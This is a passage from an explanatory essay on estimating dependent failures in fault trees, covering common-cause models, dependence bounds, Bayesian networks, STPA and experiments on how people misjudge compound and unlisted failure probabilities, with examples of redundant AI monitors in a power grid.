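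Adding monitors helps little when their failures are dependent. If failures were independent, a third monitor would cut the joint miss rate by a factor of 20. With a beta factor of 0.2, it cuts the rate only from 0.0116 to 0.0101, because the shared cause still makes all three monitors miss 1 error in 100.

Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give typical beta factors of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. Those values are for hardware. Two monitors that run on the same trained model share nearly their whole design, so an analyst has no good reason to use a figure from that range for them.

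### Groups of more than two

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause fails every component in the group. That makes no difference for a pair, but in a group of four a shared cause might fail only two or three. The multiple Greek letter model handles this by adding a parameter for the probability that a failure shared by two components also reaches a third, and so on. The alpha-factor model uses the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

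Both models need more data than the beta factor, and little is available. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes the records of common-cause events as sparse, open to interpretation and slow to reflect new equipment. Its example is a pair of emergency diesel generators, for which US industry data give a two-component alpha factor of 0.0138. At that rate, the 52 generator failures in the paper's historical database would include, on average, fewer than one double failure.

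To make up for the shortage, Bui and colleagues simulated one way the generators can fail, fatigue cracks in a coupling on an oil line. The simulation gave an alpha factor of about 0.0023 for that mechanism. Because the mechanism accounted for only one of the 52 recorded failures, the overall figure changed little, to 0.0136. The chance of a poor repair contributed more to the uncertainty than the physics of the cracks did. A vendor who retrains both of a utility's monitors would create a similar link between them, and each retraining would also make the old failure records less relevant.

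In large groups, the choice of model can matter more than the beta factor. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of simultaneous failure after setting them all to the same pairwise beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also take out one particular other component. The models therefore agree about every pair. They disagree about how many of 30 components the first failure event takes out on average:

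| Pairwise beta factor | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20 per cent | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50 per cent | 1.94 | 15.0 |

The low figures come from the lethal-shock model, which is the beta-factor model applied to the whole system. At 20 per cent, 120 out of every 121 failure events disable a single component, and the other disables all 30. The high figures come from the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock fails each component with a fixed probability. Lagos and Ávila included no separate failures in this model, so at 20 per cent every event is a shock that disables about six components.

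Which model is more cautious depends on how many simultaneous failures the system can survive. Suppose it has 30 components and fails if it loses six or more at once. Starting with all 30 working, the binomial model produces shocks that disable six or more about 2.9 times per average component lifetime, compared with 0.2 times for the lethal-shock model. If the system needs only one working component, the lethal-shock model gives the higher risk, because all 30 components almost never fail together in the binomial model. Engineers can't tell from data on pairs of components which model is right, so they have to consider the cause of the failures. A faulty update sent to 30 substations resembles a lethal shock, while a storm that causes only some of the controllers to malfunction is closer to the binomial model.

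### Dependence bounds

An analyst who knows nothing about dependence can still calculate limits. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet published them in 1935. For two events, they are:

- AND: at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B)
- OR: at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) (or 1, if that is more than 1)

These dependence bounds put the probability that at least one of the ten functions fails between 0.001 and 0.01, and the probability that both monitors miss an error between 0 and 0.05. If we assume nothing about how the twelve components depend on one another, the probability of the top event is between 0 and 0.01. The upper limit is 400 times the probability calculated by assuming independence. The system reaches this limit if the functions fail on separate demands and both monitors miss every failure.

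That limit applies when the 5 per cent miss rate is a share of all demands, which may not hold on the demands where a function fails. If engineers have measured the 5 per cent on errors that the functions really made, each monitor catches 95 per cent of those errors, and the upper limit drops to 0.0005. Testing the monitors on real errors instead of planted ones therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 20, even if it doesn't show whether the monitors miss the same errors.

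*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) applies the bounds to a well-known fault tree for a pressure tank. The system fails if the tank fails, if a certain relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. The paper replaces the exact failure probabilities with ranges, such as 0.00005 to 0.00015 for the pressure switch, then relaxes the assumption that failures are independent.

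| Dependence | Lowest probability of failure | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0000295 | 0.0000405 |
| Partly known | 0.0000295 | 0.0000655 |
| Unknown | 0.0000250 | 0.0001905 |

The highest value rises because of the tree's only AND gate. If the parts are independent, the probability that the pressure switch and one of its partners both fail is at most about 0.00000003, which an analyst could safely ignore. If the dependence is unknown, that probability could be as high as the probability that the switch itself fails, which is up to 0.00015.

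The middle row assumes a correlation of only 0.15 at that gate. For two events with correlation ρ,

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ√(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))).

For the two monitors, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ, so a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, nearly triples it.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also asked whether the tank met a requirement of no more than 1 failure in 10,000. They described the relays with probability boxes, pairs of curves that enclose every probability distribution consistent with limited data. The chance of meeting the requirement was at least 97 per cent assuming independence and at least 88 per cent with partly known dependence. With unknown dependence, it was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent. That range is too wide to justify approving the tank, and it shows that the case for approval rests almost entirely on what engineers know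 about dependence.

### Shared hard conditions

Knowing why components fail together can narrow these ranges. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written in this way fails on input x. On any one input, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

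P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the independent estimate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The probability that two such programs fail together is therefore at least as high as the independent estimate, and equals it only if all inputs are equally hard.

The component from the storm example has an average failure rate of 0.0011 when storms make up 1 per cent of demands. Suppose that a utility installs two such components, and that they fail independently of each other in any given weather.

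| Weather | Share of demands | Both fail in that weather | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Storm | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The two components fail together on about 1 demand in 10,000. Assuming independence and squaring their average failure rate gives about 1 in 830,000, which is too low by a factor of 83. Yet the components share no parts or faults, and neither affects the other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that AI-written software behaves this way. Its 48 program versions produced 3.7 times as many coincident failures as would be expected if they failed independently.

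Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition for when several versions are better than one. A condition is needed because majority voting can make failure more likely. If three programs each get an input wrong 60 per cent of the time, their majority gets it wrong 65 per cent of the time. Voting reduces failures on easy inputs but increases them on the hardest ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how common the hardest inputs are.

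The same reasoning applies to a component and the monitor that checks it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives one difficulty function to the part that makes errors and another to the part that looks for them. The true rate of undetected errors then equals the independent estimate plus the covariance of the two functions, which is positive if both parts do worse in the same conditions. Suppose a monitor misses 4.5 per cent of errors in ordinary weather and 55 per cent in storms. Averaged over all demands, its miss rate is 5 per cent. But 91 per cent of the storm-prone component's failures happen in storms, so the monitor misses about half of them, and undetected errors are ten times as common as the independent estimate. A monitor can therefore pass its tests and still miss many of a component's errors in service. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that independence is a property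 of a pair, so the same monitor may be independent of one component and strongly dependent on another.

Covariance can also be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods, and shows that using different methods reduces simultaneous failures. Suppose that the second component works well in storms but fails on 1 in 10 demands in fog, that fog also makes up 1 per cent of demands, and that fog and storms never coincide. The two components then fail together on about 1 demand in 4.8 million, roughly a sixth of the independent estimate. A utility that buys two components with different weaknesses therefore reduces its risk by more than independence would suggest, provided it has tested them enough to know what those weaknesses are.

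Earthquakes pose the same problem for nuclear plants because a single earthquake shakes every pump and cabinet at once. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats the joint probability that an earthquake will cause two or more components to fail as the fundamental question. It concentrates on the equipment for which this probability changes the overall assessment.

### A shared unknown failure rate

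Components can also be dependent in an analyst's calculation because the analyst doesn't know their failure rate. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. An NRC lecture on nuclear risk assessment gives the true failure rate of a safety relief valve as an example. If two valves are of the same type, the same unknown rate applies to both.

Suppose that both monitors use the same new model. The analyst is 90 per cent sure that each misses 1 per cent of errors, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the model is bad at this task and each monitor misses 41 per cent. The average miss rate is still 5 per cent:

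0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05.

The joint miss rate is not 0.05 × 0.05, however, because the monitors are either both good or both bad:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169.

This is almost seven times the figure of 0.0025 for independent monitors, even though the calculation assumes that the monitors miss errors independently once the true rate is known. Nearly all of the probability comes from the unlikely case of a bad model. An analyst who multiplies the two 5 per cent averages will overlook the effect of that case.

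Testing reduces this kind of dependence quickly. Suppose one monitor catches ten errors in a row. A bad monitor would do so only about once in 200 attempts, so the probability that the model is bad falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and the joint miss rate falls from 0.0169 to about 0.0002. In the storm example, more testing can measure how often the components fail together, but it can't make them do so less often.

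Analysts often run a simulation that repeatedly draws a possible failure rate for each component. In each run, they have to use one drawn value for all identical components to keep the link between them. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues note that most analyses instead treat the uncertainties about different rates as independent, and find that this choice can change the result as much as the correlation between the failures themselves. Two monitors built on one model may have the same unknown miss rate and also perform poorly in the same weather, so an analyst has to include both kinds of dependence.

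### Bayesian networks, copulas and dynamic fault trees

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the values of its direct causes. The storm example needs three variables and five numbers: the share of demands that occur in storms, and each component's failure rate in storms and in ordinary weather. The network gives the correct joint failure rate without a beta factor or correlation.

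*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) compares a causal Bayesian network with a fault tree for a car that detects objects with two different sensors. In the network, dense traffic both hides objects from the first sensor and degrades the second. The fault tree treated traffic and hidden objects as independent, and ranked hidden objects third among four conditions by their effect on missed detections, while the network ranked them first. The network could also separate the ways traffic affects detection. About 82 per cent of the effect came through the second sensor and 2 per cent through hidden objects. The remaining 15 per cent or so appeared only when traffic degraded both sensors at once.

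A causal network can also predict the effect of a design change. In another example by Gansch and colleagues, detection is better in bright scenes, but only because sunny weather both brightens the scene and improves detection. Brightening the camera images would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 per cent.

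All of these numbers are invented, as Gansch and colleagues acknowledge, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence that it gives better predictions. The comparison also slightly understates what fault trees can do. An analyst can place a shared cause in several branches of a tree, as Ruijters and Stoelinga did with the power supply, or draw separate trees for storms and ordinary weather. This works for a few yes-or-no causes but becomes unwieldy when a dozen conditions influence one another. The network is also difficult to use in that case, because its tables grow with every added cause and most combinations have little data.

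BMW used Bayesian networks in developing a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach with simplified numbers. Three sensors vote on whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and in 1,000 encounters they miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the vote fails in about 1 encounter in 90,000. Demonstrating that by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, so analysing the sensors separately reduces the number of encounters needed by a factor of 100.

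The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If some shared cause blinded all three sensors on 1 encounter in 10,000, the vote would fail ten times as often, and there would be a 90 per cent chance of not seeing this in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues support the independence assumption by using different kinds of sensor with separate training data, and they model known shared causes explicitly. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its braking distance. They mention beta-factor models as an alternative but warn that rare failures provide little data for estimating the dependence.

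Copulas are useful when an analyst has data on how quantities vary together but cannot clearly explain why. A copula is a formula that combines the separate probabilities of several events into a joint probability, so the analyst can estimate each component's failure rate first and then account for the dependence between components. Werling and colleagues fitted one to data from customers' cars, which showed a correlation of 0.24 between two measures of how a neighbouring vehicle intrudes into the lane. Data on joint failures are much scarcer than driving data of this kind.

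Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used the most common type, the Gaussian copula, for errors by large language models. Each model's chance of error depends partly on a factor that all the models share, such as the difficulty of the question. They proved that combining ever more equally accurate models doesn't bring the error rate down to zero. It approaches

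Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where ε is the error rate of one model, ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, no number of models can get the combined error rate below 1 per cent. The result applies to models that answer the same true-or-false question and pool their answers. It doesn't carry over directly to monitors, where one alarm is enough.

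The choice of copula is an assumption. With ρ at 0.5, a Gaussian copula gives the two monitors a joint miss rate of 0.0122, close to the 0.0116 from a beta factor of 0.2. For three monitors it gives 0.0050, about half the beta-factor result of 0.0101. An analyst with data only on pairs could defend either three-monitor figure.

Neither a copula nor an ordinary Bayesian network represents the order in which failures occur. That order matters when one failure puts more strain on the remaining components. Suppose that two pumps share a load, that each fails about once in 1,000 days, and that a repair takes ten days. If the surviving pump's failure rate stayed the same, it would have a 1 per cent chance of failing before the repair was finished. If the full load makes it fail ten times as fast, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. Similarly, an operator who has to handle every alarm after an automatic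 monitor fails could become more likely to make a mistake.

Dynamic fault trees add special gates for dependent failures, for instance a gate for a spare that starts only after the main unit fails. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, propose a more flexible version. The analyst keeps the ordinary fault tree, identifies the groups of components that affect one another, and builds a small time-based model of each group. Each model yields joint probabilities, which replace the products of individual probabilities in the original calculation. Tolo and Andrews argue that with the usual alternative, adding cautious assumptions to a static tree, analysts cannot tell how cautious the result is.

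Their method confines the difficult modelling to small groups, which is necessary because the number of combinations doubles with each component. Three components that each work or fail have eight possible combinations of states, while the ten functions and two monitors together have 4,096. For each group, the analyst also has to know how a component's failure rate changes when another fails. A manufacturer might be able to measure that for pumps, but somebody would have to test how an AI component performs when it starts receiving another's traffic.

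### Accidents in which no part fails

All of these methods start from a list of failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that many accidents in software-heavy systems involve no failed part. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The likely cause was that the landing legs' sensors produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which the software treated as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the lander was still above the surface. The sensors and the software worked as specified, so a list of component failures would not have included the event.

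A power grid could have a similar problem even if no model produces a wrong output. Suppose one model forecasts a high evening price, and many battery owners use models that respond by saving their charge for the evening. The evening peak disappears, the grid runs short of power in the afternoon, and the forecasting model learns from the distorted result before making the next day's forecast. Each model can be accurate on its own test data, but the feedback between them causes the problem. A Bayesian network can't represent this feedback unless the analyst splits the network into time steps, because its arrows can't form a loop. A dynamic fault tree can represent timing, but only for failures that somebody has put in the tree. Dependence bounds don't help either, since they cover only the listed events.

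Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. The next step is to draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to which equipment, and what information comes back. For every command, the analyst then asks when it would be unsafe:

- if the controller doesn't give it
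- if the controller gives it in the wrong situation
- if it comes too early, too late or out of order
- if it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each of these, such as a controller having outdated information about the equipment. For the grid's dispatch model, the analyst could find that a correct instruction might arrive after conditions have changed. STPA assigns no probabilities because Leveson doubts that anyone can give meaningful ones for design errors and software behaviour.

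Engineers who use fault trees can reply that a basic event can be any undesired condition, not just a broken part, so "the software shuts off the engines too early" could have gone into the lander's tree once somebody had thought of it. They can add that STPA also depends on what its analysts think of, and that without likelihoods, a utility can't tell from a list of unsafe commands which one to fix first or whether the system meets a numerical safety target. These are good points, but the first supports part of Leveson's argument, since thinking of the event was the difficult step, and STPA gives analysts a more systematic way to look for it.

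Analysts can use the two approaches together, and ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends both STPA and an adapted form of fault tree analysis. Gansch and colleagues think that such methods are still either too abstract for AI or dependent on assumptions that don't hold for AI. An analyst who finds an unsafe interaction with STPA and adds it to a fault tree still has to estimate its probability. Testing the components separately can't provide that estimate, because each component passes. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to run the components together about 3,000 times without a failure to rule out an interaction that occurs on 1 demand in 1,000.

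## Experiments on how people judge systems that can fail in many ways

When neither tests nor service records supply a failure rate, an engineer has to estimate it by judgement. Deciding which failures to include in the fault tree also takes judgement. Psychologists have found two errors in such judgements. People misjudge the combined probability of several failures they know about, and they allow too little for failures missing from the list in front of them. The fault tree's gate formulas correct only the first error.

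### The combined probability of known failures

Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports experiments in which people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973) gives examples with bags of red and white marbles, where the player puts each marble back before drawing again.

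| Gamble | How to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | Draw red from a bag that is 50 per cent red | 0.50 |
| All of several events | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 per cent red | 0.48 |
| At least one of several events | Draw red at least once in seven draws from a bag that is 10 per cent red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and most preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red. Both times, they chose the bet that was less likely to win. The bet on at least one red has the structure of an OR gate, like a system that fails if any of its seven parts fails. If each part independently fails 10 per cent of the time, the system fails 52 per cent of the time. People who would rather bet on a 50 per cent chance are treating this system as more reliable than it is.

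Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern by anchoring, a tendency to start from an available number, here the probability of a single draw, and adjust it too little. On this account, someone who starts at 10 per cent stops before reaching 52, and someone who starts at 90 per cent stops before reaching 48. Bar-Hillel likewise found that estimates for combined events are biased towards the probability of the components.

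Anchoring also appears in simpler tasks. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. In another, high-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order.

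The marble gambles show the direction of the error but not its size. A wrong choice lowers the player's chance of winning by only two percentage points, and a choice between bets doesn't reveal what probability the player had in mind. People make large errors in the multiplication task, but they work under severe time pressure and with whole numbers instead of probabilities.

In the ten-function example, an engineer who anchors on one function's failure probability of 0.001 would guess too low for the OR gate, where the answer is 0.00996. Anchoring on a monitor's miss rate of 0.05 would lead to too high a guess for the AND gate, where the answer is 0.0025 if the monitors are independent. If the monitors instead have a beta factor of 0.2, the correct figure is 0.0116, so a guess of 0.01 would happen to be closer than 0.0025.

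An engineer who calculates how the probabilities in a fault tree combine avoids these errors at that step, but can still make them when estimating the probability of a basic event. For example, "the demand forecast is badly wrong" may look like a single failure, but a broken weather feed, a missed update or an unusual holiday could each cause it. If the engineer assigns the event one probability by judgement, the tree has no OR gate to combine the probabilities of these causes.

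### A car that fails to start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) reports the best-known experiment on unlisted failures. A later review, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the experiment's wording and main results. The researchers showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches.

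Two more groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Their instructions warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover every possibility and that the "all other problems" branch was for the rest. The table gives each group's average answers as percentages.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
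| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

A student who sees the first pruned tree should move the starting, ignition and mischief failures into "all other problems". Going by the answers for the full tree, that branch should have received 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8 per cent, but it received 14.0. In the second pruned tree it should have received 61.1 per cent, but it received 22.7.

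These answers are close to what the students would have given if they had forgotten the missing branches (starters, ignition and mischief) and divided the 100 trips among the remaining branches in the same proportions as the full-tree group. They would then have given the battery 26.4/61.1, or 43.2 per cent, which is exactly what they gave it. They would have given all other problems 12.8 per cent, slightly less than the actual 14.0. The students who saw the second pruned tree did slightly better, giving all other problems 22.7 per cent instead of the 16.7 that complete forgetting would produce.

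A second study found the same distortion in the shares. More importantly for risk assessment, people who saw a pruned tree, with its shorter list of causes, also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

Fischhoff and colleagues compared the pruned-tree answers with those of students who saw more branches, not with repair records, so the experiment measures consistency between groups rather than accuracy. The full-tree group may also have given too little to "all other problems", in which case the true shortfall is larger than the shortfall in the table.

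### Mechanics, doctors and engineers

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree. The table compares them with the students. The third column shows the share people would assign to "all other problems" if they completely forgot the missing branches, and the last column shows the share they would assign if they fully allowed for them.

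| Group | Full tree | If forgotten | Actual answer | If fully allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, though the results can be read more favourably. The mechanics went about a third of the way from ignoring the missing branches to allowing for them fully, while the students who saw the same tree went about 4 per cent of the way. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only 29 mechanics, and their answer was still less than half of what it should have been.

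Underestimating the share of unlisted failures has a moderate effect on the total failure probability in this case. An engineer who knows the probability of the listed failures can scale it up to allow for the rest. With the mechanics' estimate that 21.5 per cent of failures are unlisted, the engineer divides by 0.785. With the consistent share of 44.1 per cent, the engineer divides by 0.559 and gets a total 1.4 times as high. The students' answers lead to totals that are too low by factors of 1.6 and 2.0. Wrongly assuming that the two monitors are independent is a more serious mistake in these examples, because it can cause an error of up to a factor of 20. But the error from unlisted failures depends on how much is missing. The researchers removed about 40 to 50 per cent of the failures from the tree, while a new kind of system could have an unlisted cause that produces more failures than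 all the listed ones combined.

Most fault trees have no branch for "all other problems". In the mechanics' case, leaving out that branch would make the total too low by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.4.

Doctors make a similar error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave it and the three extra diagnoses a combined 69 per cent. The probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31 per cent with the short list to 16 per cent with the long one.

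In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully for pruned branches.

None of these experiments tested people who build fault trees professionally, so applying the results to risk analysts requires some guesswork. Every week, mechanics see cars that won't start, and they soon learn whether a diagnosis was right. An analyst who judges rare failures of a new AI component gets hardly any such feedback, which could make the error larger. But the mechanics filled in a questionnaire from memory, while an analyst can consult incident records, work through a checklist and ask colleagues to look for gaps, any of which could make the error smaller. The experiments show that people who rely on intuition make the error even when they know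 the machine well, but they didn't measure how much a full professional review would reduce it.

Some evidence suggests that engineers are overconfident in other estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. However, they all judged the same embankment, so an unusual foundation could have misled all seven.

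Larger studies of other groups found similar results. When people give ranges that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, the value falls outside the range in 20 to 50 per cent of cases, not 2 per cent. An expert's estimate of a failure rate therefore probably needs a wider range than the expert gives it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that experienced research psychologists trusted small samples too much, which suggests that people trained in statistics still make such errors when they judge by intuition.

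### Why people give unlisted causes too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the pruned-tree result:

- Availability: people judge a cause as likely if it comes to mind easily, and causes that are not on the page come to mind less easily.
- Ambiguity: people remember a missing cause but assign it to one of the listed branches, because the boundaries between branches are unclear.
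- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, so they expect the rest to be rare.

To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow studied two steps individually. They asked people to come up with causes of a fault, which isolated availability, and to sort causes into categories, which showed how much ambiguity there was. They also varied the credibility of the story behind the tree. They found that availability was a broad problem, and that ambiguity added to it wherever causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though people had definite expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like.

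If an engineer never thinks of a corrupted weather feed (an availability problem), the total omits its probability. If the engineer thinks of it but counts it under "forecasting model fails" (an ambiguity problem), the total can still be right, and only the ranking of causes is wrong. The utility might then retrain the model when it should have fixed the feed. Clearer definitions of the branches would help only with ambiguity.

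Russo and Kolzow's credibility result suggests that people would assign too little probability to the causes missing from a fault tree even if they didn't trust the person who drew it. This counts against the defence that participants may have assumed a professional's fault tree covered the main causes, just as people sensibly assume that a list in ordinary conversation covers the main points.

Ofir examined whether availability depends on the number of causes people recall or on how easy the recall feels. People who had to think of many reasons for failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of a few. The longer task felt harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, people who knew less about the subject showed this pattern, while those who knew more were influenced by the causes they recalled.

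### When a longer list raises estimates too far

The pruned-tree experiments seem to recommend the most detailed tree possible. But detail can also push estimates too high. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In the theory, each description A has some amount of support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

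s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)).

Replacing a general description with a list of the specific cases it covers, which the theory calls unpacking, generally increases support. Suppose "the forecast fails" has a support of 1 and "the forecast works" has a support of 9. The judged probability of failure is then 1/10, or 10 per cent. If listing three ways to fail raises the support for failure to 1.5, the judged probability becomes 1.5/10.5, or about 14 per cent, without any new evidence. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect, so a detailed account of a system's safeguards should make its failure seem less likely.

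Redelmeier and colleagues tested this on 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. They all read about the same patient, a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14 per cent |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26 per cent |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55 per cent |
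| Lives for more than ten years | 69 per cent |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the four probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. The average in every group was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature, which is evidence that the estimates were too high as well as inconsistent.

The question itself could have been a hint, since a researcher who asks about death within a year may seem to have a reason for asking. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the physicians knew others were judging different outcomes. They also asked 149 medical students a version of the question with only two outcomes. Half estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78 and 21 per cent, a total of 99. If people simply exaggerated the chance of whatever they had to judge,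 the total should have been well above 100.

An engineer building a fault tree could repeat the physicians' error by splitting an AI function's failure into four exclusive causes, asking a different expert about each, and adding the answers at an OR gate. The total may be much too high, because nothing in the tree forces the four answers to agree with the function's overall failure rate. In the car experiment, the shares had to add up to 100, so splitting a branch mainly moved failures between branches. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

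However, people who saw only the name of a branch gave it about the same share as people who saw all the problems under it. This does not fit well with the simplest version of support theory, in which any added detail raises a judged probability. The number of separate estimates may matter more than the amount of description. If so, an analyst building a fault tree can describe a basic event as fully as necessary without inflating its probability, but should be careful about splitting it into several events that each need their own estimate.

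The effect of unpacking also depends on which cases are named. Wisniewski and co-authors found no evidence that unpacking reliably raises judged probability, and naming an unrepresentative case lowered it. They suggest that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. If so, a question about "failure from rodent damage or any other cause" could get a lower estimate than a question about "failure". Recent work still finds the usual effect. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that listing the components of a trip raised people's estimates of its carbon emissions, although the higher estimates had no direct effect on switching from plane to train.

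People's estimates tend to be too low when a tree is incomplete and too high when it is finely split. The size of each error depends on the branches, so one cannot be relied on to cancel the other. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about a nuclear waste site by listing the improbable ways it could leak. The audience may leave more worried because they had not realised so many things could go wrong. A designer could use the same list to find a path that the analysis had missed.

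### Remedies

Naming the missing causes is the remedy with the clearest effect. It raised the Stanford doctors' estimate from 50 to 69 per cent, and it is the difference between the pruned and full trees in the car experiment. It also changed decisions when Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it mentioned four further possibilities. But this remedy requires somebody to think of the cause first. The experimenters knew which branches they had removed, while an analyst working on a new AI system doesn't know what is missing.

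Asking analysts to search for further causes before they give an estimate is less reliable. Ofir's results suggest that people with little knowledge of a system may lower their estimate after a long and difficult search. It may be better to ask them for only a few causes, or to have someone else make the estimate after they search. People with more knowledge respond to what they recall, so a longer search should help them, but this is an inference from the experiments, and Ofir did not test it on engineers.

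Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities reduces the inflation from unpacking, according to *Support Theory*. It doesn't remove the problem of missing branches, since the car experiment asked about 100 delayed trips and still produced a large error. The wording of a frequency question can also change the answer a great deal. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated the number of deaths, which came to 6 per 100,000. The actual figure was 1. The second wording was more accurate for influenza but less accurate for pregnancy, where it gave 24 deaths per 100,000. The first wording gave 67, and the actual rate was 250. An engineer who has to guess a failure rate could answer the question in several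 forms and treat large differences between the answers as a sign that the guess is unreliable.

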